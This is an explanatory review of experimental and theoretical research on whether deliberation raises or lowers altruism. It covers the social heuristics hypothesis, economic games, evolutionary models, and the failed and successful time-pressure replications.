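# Does reflection make people more or less altruistic?

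## What is meant by reflection and by altruism

Reflection is thinking that can revise a first response. It may take seconds, as when a shopper reconsiders a donation at the till, or years, as when a philosopher works out what she owes to strangers. In experiments, altruism means giving up something to benefit others, whatever the motive. Psychologists and economists have studied how reflection affects altruism for two decades, mostly by having people divide small sums of money. Philosophers have been interested in the question for longer, because many of them trust moral judgements that survive reflection more than first reactions.

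Opposite answers both sound plausible. A woman who finds a wallet may want to keep the cash until she thinks of its owner. The same woman may promise $20 to a street collector and then, given a minute, remember the rent. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, call the view that thought restrains selfish impulses "deliberate prosociality" and the view that it restrains generous ones "deliberate selfishness". The best-known case for deliberate selfishness comes from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, who proposed that people pick up cooperative habits in daily life, where cooperation usually pays, and that thinking undermines those habits when it doesn't. (That proposal grew into the social heuristics hypothesis.)

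De Neys (2023) points out in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that both views assume one kind of choice comes from intuition, meaning fast, low-effort processing, and that making the other choice takes slow thought to correct that intuition. They disagree only about how people treat anonymous strangers they meet once. Nobody doubts that a parent can share food with a child without thinking about it.

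### Four kinds of reflection

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "reflection" for four things. One is deliberation, which is slow, effortful thinking about a single decision and lasts seconds to minutes. The evidence about cause and effect is strongest for deliberation because experimenters can randomly assign people to do more or less of it. But the amounts of thinking are small, and many of the studies distinguish "intuitive" from "deliberate" answers only by whether people gave them before or after ten seconds.

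Reflection as a trait is a stable disposition to think analytically. Researchers usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick questions. In the most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people are inclined to say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The test is meant to identify people who stop and check their first answer, but scores also depend on numeracy and intelligence, and many participants have seen the questions before. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, cite a correlation of only 0.18 between the time people spend on the questions and getting them right, which is low for a measure of stopping to think. Experimenters also can't randomly assign a disposition, so if high scorers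 are more or less generous, their schooling may be the reason.

Sustained exposure to arguments is another kind of reflection. A student in an ethics course or a citizen in a long discussion group encounters reasons and facts that are new to her, which she wouldn't get from ten extra seconds alone to decide how much to give. So a finding that brief delays don't change giving is weak evidence of what a semester of moral philosophy would do.

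Finally, idealised reflection is the hypothetical thinking of someone with full information, sound reasoning and ample time. It appears in moral theory and in proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Nobody has ever observed idealised reflection, so applying evidence about real thinking to it requires a further argument that the two are similar in the relevant way.

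### Three outcomes

"More altruistic" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to how much a person gives up, whom she helps, or what she judges to be right, and any of these can change without the others.

Suppose a woman learns that a neighbour's child and a child abroad have the same illness and that money would help each equally. Her first impulse is to give $100 to the neighbour's child and nothing to the other. After thinking about it for an evening, she instead gives $40 to each. She has become less altruistic by the measure most experiments use, which is the total given, because her total fell from $100 to $80. But her giving is now impartial, meaning that it gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever and wherever the people are. She may also have concluded that she ought to give $200, in which case her moral judgement has become more demanding even though she gives less.

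A simple formula makes the point more exact. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, describes a standard measure, social value orientation, which treats a person as if she were maximising

a × (her own payoff) + b × (the other person's payoff).

Someone with b = 0 cares only about herself, and someone with a = b values the other person's money as much as her own. But the formula includes only one other person. To describe whom she helps, it would need a separate b for the neighbour, the foreigner and perhaps the animal, and impartiality would require these to be equal. A game with one anonymous stranger, or three interchangeable ones, can show how large b is for strangers, but not whether the player would have treated her cousin differently.

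### The games

Studies of this question most often use the public goods game. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran it in 21 laboratories with the same script. In their version, each participant joins a group with three other people in the room, without knowing which three. Each gets $4 and decides how much of it, if any, to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among the four. The game then ends, and nobody gets a chance to reward or punish anyone.

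If everyone contributes everything, each player earns $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others give theirs, she earns $10 and they earn $6 each. The same arithmetic fills in the other cases:

| Players who give all $4 | Each giver earns | Each player who keeps the $4 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four | $8 | – |
| Three | $6 | $10 |
| Two | $4 | $8 |
| One | $2 | $6 |
| None | – | $4 |

A player ends up $2 richer by keeping her money than by giving it, whatever the others do. Each dollar she contributes becomes two, and she gets back 50 cents while the other three share $1.50. Capraro explains that the game poses a dilemma whenever the giver's return on each unit is less than one (so that giving costs her money) but more than one divided by the number of players (so that the group gains). With four players, the return must be between 0.25 and 1, and here it is 0.5.

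The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players, who can each cooperate or defect. In the version biologists favor, cooperating means paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. If the cost is $1 and the benefit is $3, two cooperators gain $2 each and two defectors gain nothing. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses $1 and the defector gains $3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

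In the dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say. Bago and colleagues gave their dictators 100 points and a choice between two splits, for instance 61 to 39 or 51 to 49. They avoided an exact half so that nobody could choose equality without looking at the numbers. The recipient gets exactly what the dictator gives up, so the game measures willingness to bear a cost for someone else when giving doesn't increase the group's total. Someone who contributes in a public goods game but keeps everything as a dictator may care more about the size of the total than about the other players' share of it.

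In all these games, when played once and anonymously, giving leaves the giver with less money. Such giving is pure cooperation, in which paying to benefit the group can never increase one's own payoff, whereas in strategic cooperation it can. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) gives the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example of strategic cooperation, since a player who cooperates today may earn cooperation tomorrow. The trust game involves both kinds. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Sending is strategic because the sender profits if the receiver returns more than was sent. Returning money is pure cooperation when the two players will never meet again.

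People who cooperate more after thinking about a repeated game may just have worked out that cooperating is in their own interest, rather than become more altruistic. Players who misread the rules may also contribute out of self-interest, because they believe that contributing makes them richer. For this reason, Bouwmeester and colleagues also checked their results without the participants who failed a comprehension test.

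### Dual-process theory

Most of the experiments rest on dual-process theory, a family of theories on which behaviour comes from two types of thinking. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which Type 1 processes run automatically once triggered and don't need working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it lets people imagine possibilities and keep them separate from what they believe is real. Type 1 processes produce a default response, which Type 2 processing may or may not change. On this account, the other features usually listed (fast against slow, unconscious against conscious, biased against correct) typically accompany one type or the other but aren't part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich warn in particular against inferring from a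 quick answer that the thinking was Type 1. They have also given up the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2", because these suggest two distinct systems in the brain, when at least the first label covers many different processes.

Critics think the retreat should go further. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that the supposed features of each type occur together, and that a theory with a single defining feature, correlated with nothing else, predicts nothing. Recent modelling also counts against two separate mechanisms. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people choose between pairs of stocks on the advice of four experts of known accuracy. One group was told to decide quickly and intuitively, the other to take its time. The deliberators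 were slower and chose better, but the same model fitted most people best in both groups. In that model, people process all the evidence in parallel until it forms one coherent picture. Glöckner and Jekel got the same result when comparing people with high and low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. These were choices about stocks and gambles, and moral choices might work differently. An experiment can show that thinking less changes what people give whether there are two mechanisms or one, so the dispute is less damaging to the question of altruism than it looks. But it is a reason not to treat "intuition" as a single faculty with a generous or a selfish character.

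### How experimenters change the amount of thinking

Experimenters can't observe deliberation directly, so they manipulate things that normally accompany it. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) tested whether such manipulations work, with 3,667 online participants in Britain. Each participant answered five puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem under one of 18 conditions, and the study measured deliberation by the number of correct answers. The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to people left to answer normally.

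Time limits are the most common method. One group must answer within, say, ten seconds, and the other must wait at least that long. Time pressure reduced correct answers by 0.38 with a ten-second limit and 0.46 with a five-second one. It also produced more wrong answers other than the tempting ones, so some of what looks like intuition under pressure is noise. Waiting ten or twenty seconds had no effect. Capraro adds that participants can think on the instruction screen before the clock starts, and that ten seconds is a long time for a gut reaction. The most serious weakness is that participants can't be made to answer in time. Only 30% of answers under the five-second limit met it, and excluding late answers can bias the comparison.

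Cognitive load limits deliberation without time pressure. Participants memorise a pattern of dots or a string of digits while they decide, which occupies the working memory that deliberation needs. The effect was small, around 0.2. Load can only reduce deliberation, because researchers have no way to give participants extra working memory.

Depletion assumes that self-control runs down with use. Participants first do something tiring, such as naming the ink colours of words that spell out other colours, and then play the game. But the depletion effect may not exist. Capraro cites meta-analyses in which it is near zero after correction for publication bias, though its defenders were still contesting those analyses in 2019.

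Priming and induction steer people towards a way of thinking. Some studies ask participants to write about a time when intuition or careful reasoning served them well. Others tell them outright to rely on emotion or on reason. The writing task had no detectable effect on the puzzles in either direction. The instruction to use emotion had a large effect, cutting correct answers by 0.53. People told to use reason reported relying on it far more (by 0.93) but solved no more puzzles than anyone else, as one would expect if they were telling the experimenter what she seemed to want to hear. This danger is worse in a giving game, because a person told to follow her emotions may guess that she is supposed to be warm-hearted.

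Two-response designs ask each person twice. In the version Bago and colleagues used, participants first chose under both a deadline and a memory load, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked. This shows who changes their mind and in which direction, which a comparison of group averages can't do. But people like to look consistent, so they may keep a first answer they would otherwise have changed. Bago and colleagues checked for this by giving the same dictator choices to a separate group who answered only once, without hurry. That group chose selfishly 43.4% of the time, against 50.4% for the final answers of the people asked twice, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 82 people in one group and 112 in the other, the check was too small to detect a modest bias. Another limit is that, in Isler and Yilmaz's study, second answers were better than hurried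 first ones but no better than those of a control group.

Time delay, instructions to reason and second answers thus all leave people deliberating about as much as they normally would. An experiment that compares answering within ten seconds with waiting ten seconds mostly tests the effect of thinking less than usual, and provides little evidence about thinking more. Isler and Yilmaz did find that training in common reasoning errors raised deliberation well above the normal level, with an effect of 0.58 for the longer version and 0.31 for the shorter. But they measured this on puzzles with right answers, and learning to doubt an intuitive answer to a puzzle may not make people think harder about how much to give a stranger.

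## The social heuristics hypothesis

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies, most of them correlational. In one, about 200 people recruited online each had 40 cents to keep or contribute in a four-person public goods game, and those who decided faster contributed more. Rand, Greene and Nowak found the same pattern in response times from their own earlier experiments. But these correlations are weak evidence of a generous first impulse. As Cone and Rand (2014) acknowledge in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, people take longer when they feel torn, whichever way their instinct leans.

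Two of the experiments therefore controlled the time. Nearly 700 people played the online game, and about 200 played in a laboratory for $4 each. In both, the hurried group, with a limit of ten seconds, gave more than the group that had to wait ten. Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, put the difference in the laboratory at 15.3 percentage points among people who kept to the time limits, but only 8.6 points among everyone assigned to them. The larger figure leaves out people in the hurried group who took too long. If slow deciders are stingier for some unrelated reason, leaving them out makes the hurried group look more generous than hurrying made it. (Much of the later dispute over failed replications concerns this choice.)

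Another experiment, with about 340 people, used a writing task instead of time constraints. Those who wrote in favour of intuition gave more than those who wrote in favour of careful reasoning. But since Isler and Yilmaz found that such a task had no effect on how well people solved puzzles, it may have raised giving without making anyone think less.

Myrseth and Wollbrant (2017), in *Cognitive foundations of cooperation revisited*, re-examined the response times in this paper and its 2014 successor and drew the opposite conclusion. Most answers took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. Average giving didn't fall steadily as decisions got slower, and among the few very fast answers, the slower ones were more generous. They argue that, if anything, the data suggest the first impulse is selfish. That conclusion is too strong, since there were few fast answers and response times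 are no better evidence for selfish instincts than for generous ones. Their point about four seconds is harder to answer, because people who take that long have had time to think a little.

### The theory, step by step

Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2014) set out an explanation for these findings in *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the social heuristics hypothesis is a claim about where rules of thumb for dealing with other people come from and when people abandon them:

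1. In daily life, cooperating usually pays, because people meet again, have reputations and can punish one another.
2. Behaviour that usually pays becomes a habit, which people apply without thinking.
3. Someone who deliberates can notice that the case in front of her is unusual, for example because a game is anonymous and ends after one round.
4. Having noticed this, she does whatever pays best in that case.

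The claim about daily life depends on a person's surroundings. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, point out that someone surrounded by people who don't cooperate does best by not cooperating, and should develop selfish habits. They expect cooperative habits in most of their participants because those participants live in Western communities with strong institutions. So the hypothesis is not that people are good by nature.

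Some direct evidence suggests that rewarded behaviour becomes habitual. Rand and Kraft-Todd describe an experiment in which people played either long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation was rewarded, or short ones, where it wasn't. The experience carried over to later one-shot games with strangers, but only among people who tended to rely on rules of thumb.

Participants can notice that a game is unusual only if they understand it, and many don't. When Cone and Rand asked 751 online players which contribution would earn them the most money, 27% answered incorrectly, even though they could take as long as they liked to read the instructions.

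The last step matters most for the question of altruism. Rand and Kraft-Todd hold that deliberation always favours selfishness in a one-shot anonymous game, because selfishness maximises the player's payoff there. But this follows only if she is trying to maximise her payoff. Suppose a woman with $4 contributes $3 out of habit, and then realises that the other players will never find out who she is. This gives her a reason to take the $3 back if she wants as much money as possible, but not if she wants the others to do well. In the latter case, she might even contribute her last dollar, since the experimenter will double it.

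The hypothesis describes only the woman who wants the money. In this theory, deliberation means working out which act benefits oneself. It doesn't include asking whether other people's interests deserve more weight or whether one's habits are fair. Even if the hypothesis is right that people give less when they see more clearly what giving costs them, that isn't evidence that they become more selfish when they examine their values.

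### Predictions and tests

The hypothesis predicts different effects of thinking depending on a person's habits and on the game.

| Habit from daily life | When giving costs the giver money | When giving earns the giver money |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Thinking lowers giving | Thinking changes nothing |
| Keep the money | Thinking changes nothing | Thinking raises giving |

Under the hypothesis, thinking can make people more cooperative, but only for strategic reasons (bottom right cell). The hypothesis also predicts that hurrying people should have little effect if they have played many one-shot games for money, because they have had the chance to learn that their everyday habits lose them money there. The 2012 paper contained hints of this. In one study, the writing task raised giving only among people new to such experiments, and in another, fast decisions were more generous only among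 people who trusted others.

Rand and Kraft-Todd tested the predictions in one experiment. They recruited 963 Americans online, put them in groups of four and gave each person 40 cents. They made participants decide how much to contribute either within ten seconds or after waiting ten seconds. They doubled the contributions in some groups, as in the ordinary game, and multiplied them by six in others. With the larger multiplier, each cent contributed returned 1.5 cents to the giver, so contributing everything was best for both the giver and the group. The researchers excluded from their main analyses the 31.6% of participants who later misidentified the contribution that was best for the group or for themselves.

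In the ordinary game, time pressure had no overall effect. Hurried players gave about 1.5 cents less than the others, a difference well within chance. Time pressure did raise giving by 11.7 cents out of 40 among people who had never played such games and who trusted others more than the median participant did, the group in which the hypothesis predicts an effect. But the whole experiment included only 34 such people who understood the payoffs, split across both versions of the game and both time conditions. A few unusually generous people could produce a difference that large, and Rand and Kraft-Todd call for bigger samples.

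When giving was profitable, time pressure changed contributions by less than a tenth of a cent. This fits the prediction, but it was not a hard test. The published regression implies that players in this version gave about 37 of their 40 cents, so time pressure could hardly have raised giving further. The result is stronger evidence against another explanation of the earlier findings, that waiting makes people give less for reasons unrelated to money, such as a wish to avoid extreme choices. People who waited and understood the payoffs still gave nearly everything.

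In the same experiment, hurrying experienced players did not lower their giving when giving was profitable, as it should have if they had acquired a selfish habit. They reported slightly less trust in their first feelings about people than newcomers did (3.70 against 3.89 on a five-point scale). Rand and Kraft-Todd infer that experience teaches people to doubt a cooperative habit without replacing it.

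Cone and Rand tried to make the game feel new by changing its wording. Half of their players read the usual instructions, about a group and its common project. The other half read that they were competing with three opponents, though the payoffs were identical. Time pressure raised giving under the competitive wording but had no significant effect under the usual one. Both results held after they added 899 participants from an earlier experiment. Their explanation is that regular participants had seen the common-project wording before and were on their guard, whereas the competitive wording was unfamiliar. But they didn't measure how familiar either wording was. It also isn't obvious that the hypothesis predicted this result, since talk of opponents might just as well have brought out competitive habits learned in sport or business.

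This flexibility is the main weakness of the hypothesis. Researchers can attribute the result to cooperative habits if hurrying people raises giving, and to experience, distrust or familiarity with the wording if it doesn't. Such explanations are convincing only when researchers specify in advance which people will respond and then recruit enough of them.

### An evolutionary model

Bear and Rand (2016) formalized the hypothesis mathematically in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*. Their model is meant to show why natural selection might produce people who cooperate by default but sometimes decide against it after deliberating. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restate the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* and then relax some of its assumptions.

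Players meet in pairs. Their game is repeated with probability p and one-shot otherwise. In a one-shot game, a player who cooperates loses c and her partner gains a larger amount, b. In a repeated game, two cooperators earn b − c each, and any other combination leaves both with nothing. (This simplifies the idea that a player who is exploited stops cooperating, so the exploiter loses the gains from future cooperation.) A player doesn't know which game she is in unless she deliberates. Deliberating involves a loss, such as lost time, that varies at random from one decision to the next. Each player has a default choice and a threshold, T, the largest loss she will accept to deliberate.

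Consider a player who cooperates by default, in a population of others like her. If she deliberates and finds that the game is repeated, she goes on cooperating, so the thought has gained her nothing. If she finds that it is one-shot, she defects and saves c, whatever her partner does. Before deliberating she can't tell which she will find, so her expected gain is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × c = (1 − p)c.

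She should deliberate only when it costs less than this. Bear and colleagues give the same result, T = c(1 − p).

Now let b = 4 and c = 1, and let the cost of deliberating be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If 60% of games are repeated, T is 0.4, so the player deliberates on 40% of her decisions. She cooperates in every repeated game and in the 60% of one-shot games where she doesn't deliberate. If 90% of games are repeated, T falls to 0.1 and she cooperates in 90% of one-shot games. So when more of her games are repeated, she deliberates less and cooperates more often with strangers she will never meet again.

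Whether cooperating is a good default depends on the decisions she doesn't think about. Compared with defecting, cooperating in those cases earns her b − c when the game is repeated and loses her c when it isn't:

p(b − c) − (1 − p)c = pb − c.

This is positive when p is greater than c/b, the condition Bear and colleagues give for intuitive cooperation to be stable. In the example, more than a quarter of games must be repeated.

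A population that always defects without thinking is also stable, because nobody in it gains by being the only cooperator, so stability isn't enough for cooperation to evolve. Bear and colleagues find which strategy selection favours by comparing the two strategies' payoffs in a population split evenly between them. With the numbers above, the intuitive cooperators do better if p² + 3p − 1 is positive, which requires p to be above about 0.303. This agrees with the value of 0.3 in their paper.

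Bear and Rand concluded that evolution never favours the opposite type, a player who defects by default and cooperates after thinking. This is because thinking in order to defect in a one-shot game saves the player c whatever the partner does, but thinking in order to cooperate in a repeated game benefits the player only if the partner cooperates too. A partner who defects by default cooperates only when she also happens to think.

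But *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that this conclusion depends on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. For example, let b = 4 and c = 1 as before, with a fifth of games repeated, and let deliberation cost 0.05 in half of all decisions and 1 in the other half. If everyone defects by default but deliberates when it costs 0.05, all cooperation comes from deliberation, and a partner in a repeated game cooperates half the time. Deliberating is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3, which is more than 0.05 and less than 1, so everyone has reason to keep deliberating only at the lower cost. Switching to cooperation as a default would gain 0.3 in repeated games but lose 0.8 in one-shot games.

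Bear and colleagues also considered players who sometimes mistake one game for the other even when they deliberate. If repeated games are common, these players may stop deliberating altogether, because a mistaken defection would end a valuable partnership. In another version, players can partly tell the games apart by intuition. Selection can then favour those who follow their intuitive cues, and deliberation raises their cooperation in repeated games. None of these changes gives a player a reason to cooperate once she has recognised a game as one-shot, because nobody in the model benefits from another player's gains.

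In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that altruists die out in this model. An altruist would cooperate in a one-shot game even after recognising it, and so would earn less than players who defect. Yet many people reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour at their own expense, and they feel sympathy for others or take pleasure in giving. Myrseth and Wollbrant argue that a model in which such people can't survive is unsuitable for deciding whether human cooperation is intuitive.

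The title of the published reply, *Our model is consistent with altruism, and helps to explain its evolution* (2016), rejects this charge. One way to defend that position is to distinguish what a player feels from what natural selection favors. The model specifies when players cooperate, but not their motives. A habit of cooperating might take the form of real sympathy, just as hunger keeps people nourished without any thought of nutrition. An intuitive cooperator could then be a sincere altruist whose sympathy evolved because it usually benefited those who felt it.

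This answers the objection only for people who give without thinking. When Bago and colleagues asked dictators only once and didn't rush them, the dictators chose the more generous split more than half the time. In the model, a player who understood the situation would always keep the larger share. The model may explain where a generous impulse comes from, but it can't fully explain what people do on reflection.

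### Rival accounts

Capraro's 2019 review extends the basic idea of the hypothesis to every one-shot game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Capraro proposes that people acting on intuition play an equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, which may be repeated and have somewhat different payoffs, while people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the one-shot game itself. For example, the real-life counterpart of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a repeated one, in which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. In the one-shot game, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

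In a later version of the review, published in 2024, Capraro proposed instead that intuition serves self-preservation. On this account, people acting on intuition avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when this might put themselves at risk) and dislike ending up with less than others. Like the social heuristics hypothesis, it traces gut reactions to what usually keeps a person out of trouble, but it gives less reason to expect generosity in general. Someone who contributes to a group project may be protecting herself from the group's anger, whereas the giver in a dictator game has nothing to fear from the recipient. If hurrying people raised giving in public goods games but not in dictator games, self-preservation could explain the difference more easily than a general habit of kindness.

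The self-control account, a form of deliberate prosociality, is further from the social heuristics hypothesis. It holds that people who think they should share do so when they resist the temptation to keep the money. In *Social dilemmas* (2014), Martinsson, Myrseth and Wollbrant argued that self-control can benefit cooperation in this way. The account doesn't imply that reflection makes everyone generous, since a person who sees nothing wrong with keeping the money has no temptation to resist.

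Some of the evidence that seems to favour a cooperative instinct fits the self-control account equally well. In mouse-tracking studies, researchers record the cursor's path as a participant chooses, and treat a bend towards the rejected option as evidence of conflict. Cone and Rand cite findings that cooperative choices involve less conflict than selfish ones, which they take as a sign that cooperation comes naturally. *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option* replies that conflict can arise from resisting an impulse, whether or not the person succeeds. Selfish choices can therefore show more conflict than cooperative ones if some people master their greed easily and others give in to it only after a struggle.

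Cone and Rand also mention that people who risked their lives to save strangers overwhelmingly describe their decision as automatic. This is good evidence that altruism can be fast, but it doesn't show where the readiness to help came from. A rescuer may have learned it because helping was rewarded, which would fit the social heuristics hypothesis, or she may have decided years earlier what sort of person she wanted to be.

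According to the social heuristics hypothesis, thinking lets a player work out which choice earns her more, so when giving is costly, hurrying her should raise her giving or leave it unchanged. According to the self-control account, thinking helps her live up to a standard she already accepts, so hurrying someone who believes she ought to share should make her share less.

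## Time-pressure experiments and their replication

Within a year, Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013) published the first challenge to the finding that hurried people give more. *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered* reported five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, and none confirmed the finding. They attributed the original result to excluding people who missed the time limit. Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior*, report that 48% of hurried participants online and 46% in the laboratory answered too late. Among people told to wait, only 19% online and 10% in the laboratory answered too early.

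The alternative is an intent-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they followed the instructions. Bouwmeester and colleagues report that neither of the two original time-pressure experiments shows a significant difference on this analysis, although the two combined do. The original evidence was therefore weaker than it had seemed, but there was still some.

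Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, ran five more experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Players had 40 cents each, and in the first experiment some had human partners while others had computers that picked their contributions at random. If cooperation is a habit learned from dealing with people, it should appear with human partners but not with computers. Time pressure had no statistically significant effect with either. Hurried players gave more than unhurried players to humans whose contributions they didn't know (20.8 cents against 17.1), but about a cent less to humans whose contributions they knew. They also gave computers 1.8 cents more when they didn't know the computers' contributions and 3.7 cents more when they did. Only three hurried players missed the time limit, and the rest took about four seconds on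 average, so slow answers can't explain the lack of a significant effect.

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester suspected that their worked example of the payoffs had put people in a calculating mood. They went back to the original instructions and, over three experiments, also restored the original slider for choosing an amount and the original way of timing the wait. The differences between hurried and delayed players were 0, −1.9 and +2.4 cents. A fifth experiment, with people new to such games, found no effect either. Testing newcomers mattered because the social heuristics hypothesis predicts little effect in experienced players, and in a 2013 survey the median American worker on the site reported having taken part in ten public goods games.

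All these groups were small. In the experiment with a difference of zero, the margin of error from 95 people's choices was about 7 cents either way, or 17% of the endowment. That is enough to hide the original effect. But Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also left out people who answered too late, and if that practice exaggerates the effect, it should have made an effect easier to find.

### Twenty-one laboratories

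In 2015 a psychology journal invited laboratories to join a joint replication of the original laboratory experiment. Rand provided the materials, vetted the protocol and suggested adding a clock to the screen. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data, and Bouwmeester and colleagues published every completed study, whatever its result. The 21 laboratories, in 12 countries, tested 3,596 people aged 18 to 34, mostly students. Half saw a clock counting down from ten seconds and had to decide before it ran out. The other half saw a clock counting up and had to think for at least ten seconds. Participants didn't know about the other condition.

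The table shows how much more the hurried group gave than the delayed group, in percentage points of the endowment, with 95% confidence intervals where Bouwmeester and colleagues report them.

| Who counts | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 8.6 (−1.84 to 19.00) | −0.37 (−2.60 to 1.86) |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

When all participants are included, the replication is consistent with a rise of at most 1.86 percentage points, or about 7 cents out of $4. The original experiment was too small to measure this kind of effect well, so its interval is wide enough to include the replication's result. According to *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019), the original had only a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations with the 153 people left after exclusions.

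The laboratories' individual results ranged from 9.4 points against the effect to 7.9 points in its favour. Chance alone would produce about that much spread, so there is little sign that hurrying people increases giving in some countries but not in others. It also didn't increase giving in the groups where the hypothesis most clearly predicts an effect. Hurried people gave 2.2 points less among the 2,000 participants who had never done anything like this game, and 0.6 points less among the 2,304 who understood the payoffs. The effect didn't detectably depend on how much participants trusted others, though Rand had suggested that trusting people might respond more. The 2019 study of trust also did not find an effect of time pressure, either in its full sample or among people who understood the game.

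### How leaving people out creates a difference

The apparently successful replication in the second row of the table depends on excluding participants who did not meet the time limit. Only 34.1% of the hurried participants met it, compared with 92.5% of those who had to wait.

Suppose that 100 people play in each condition and that time pressure changes nobody's behaviour. In each condition, half the people decide fast and give 80% of their money, and the other half decide slowly and give 40%. People in both conditions therefore give 60% on average, and an intent-to-treat analysis correctly finds no difference.

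If the analysis excludes everyone who broke the time limit, the hurried group loses its 50 slow people, and the 50 who remain give 80%. The delayed group loses nobody, because fast deciders can follow the instruction by waiting, so its average is still 60%. The hurried group now seems to give 20 percentage points more, although the time pressure made nobody give more.

Something very similar happened at the University of Copenhagen, one of the 21 laboratories. Its 107 hurried participants gave 53.5% on average, less than the 61% given by its 109 delayed participants. The compliant-only analysis included 42 of the hurried participants, who gave 73.3% on average, and 100 of the delayed ones, who gave 60%. The 65 hurried participants it excluded had given about 41% on average. Excluding non-compliant participants changed a difference of 7.5 points against the hypothesis into one of 13.3 points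 in its favour.

Selection could produce the whole 10.37-point difference across all the laboratories if people who can decide within ten seconds give about 16 points more than people who can't. A gap of that size is plausible, since Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that people who decide faster give more.

### Rand's reply

Rand replied in a commentary published with the replication. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, he accepted that the null result raised "important questions about the existence of a causal effect". But he thought the data were ambiguous, because either selection or a real effect of time pressure could have produced them, and he presented further analyses supporting a real effect. Isler, Maule and Starmer's *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) explains the reasoning behind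 this position. People who took longer than ten seconds may never have relied on intuition, so counting them dilutes the effect on people who did.

This is a fair objection, and some arithmetic shows how far it goes. When told to hurry, 34.1% of participants answered within ten seconds. When told to wait, 7.5% did so anyway. The instructions therefore changed which side of the ten-second line people fell on for about 27% of them. If answering quickly had really raised those people's giving by 10.37 points, the average for everyone should have risen by

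0.27 × 10.37 ≈ 2.8 points,

which is more than the 1.86 points that the replication allows. An effect of up to about 7 points on those people would have been diluted enough to escape notice. So the test was weak, as Rand's defenders hold, but not weak enough to rescue the compliant-only figure.

Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, did a more careful version of this calculation using each participant's data. They compared the groups as randomly assigned, then scaled up the difference to account for people who ignored the instructions. The estimated effect of deciding quickly was less than 1.5 points and indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval that lay within about 5.5 points of zero.

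Both calculations assume that time pressure had no effect on people who missed the limit. It probably had some effect, because in 20 of the 21 laboratories the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the delayed group between 22 and 34. Many latecomers were hurrying. If thinking less makes people more generous, some of them should have become more generous too, which makes the null result harder to explain away. Bouwmeester and colleagues also point out that for the difference among compliant participants to be real when the overall difference is zero, hurrying would have to make latecomers *less* generous than people told to wait. The social heuristics hypothesis gives no reason to expect that.

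### Experiments in which most people answered in time

A more direct response to Rand is to design the experiment so that people do answer in time. Everett and colleagues managed this with a prisoner's dilemma. Participants first had to fill in the payoffs of an example game correctly, so that they could understand the real one quickly. The limit was 15 seconds, slightly less than the 17 that people in a pilot study typically took without time pressure. People in the delayed condition then played an extra round under time pressure, and Everett and colleagues removed anyone who missed the deadline in that round. The exclusions therefore removed the same kind of person from both conditions, and only nine people from each.

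Of the 1,140 people in the final sample, 63% cooperated under time pressure, 57% with no instructions about time and 49% after a forced wait. The 14-point gap between the hurried and delayed groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted when the partner belonged to a rival team. Neither selection nor confusion about the rules can explain the gap. Everett and colleagues had also registered their design and analysis in advance. This is probably the best evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis from any time-pressure experiment.

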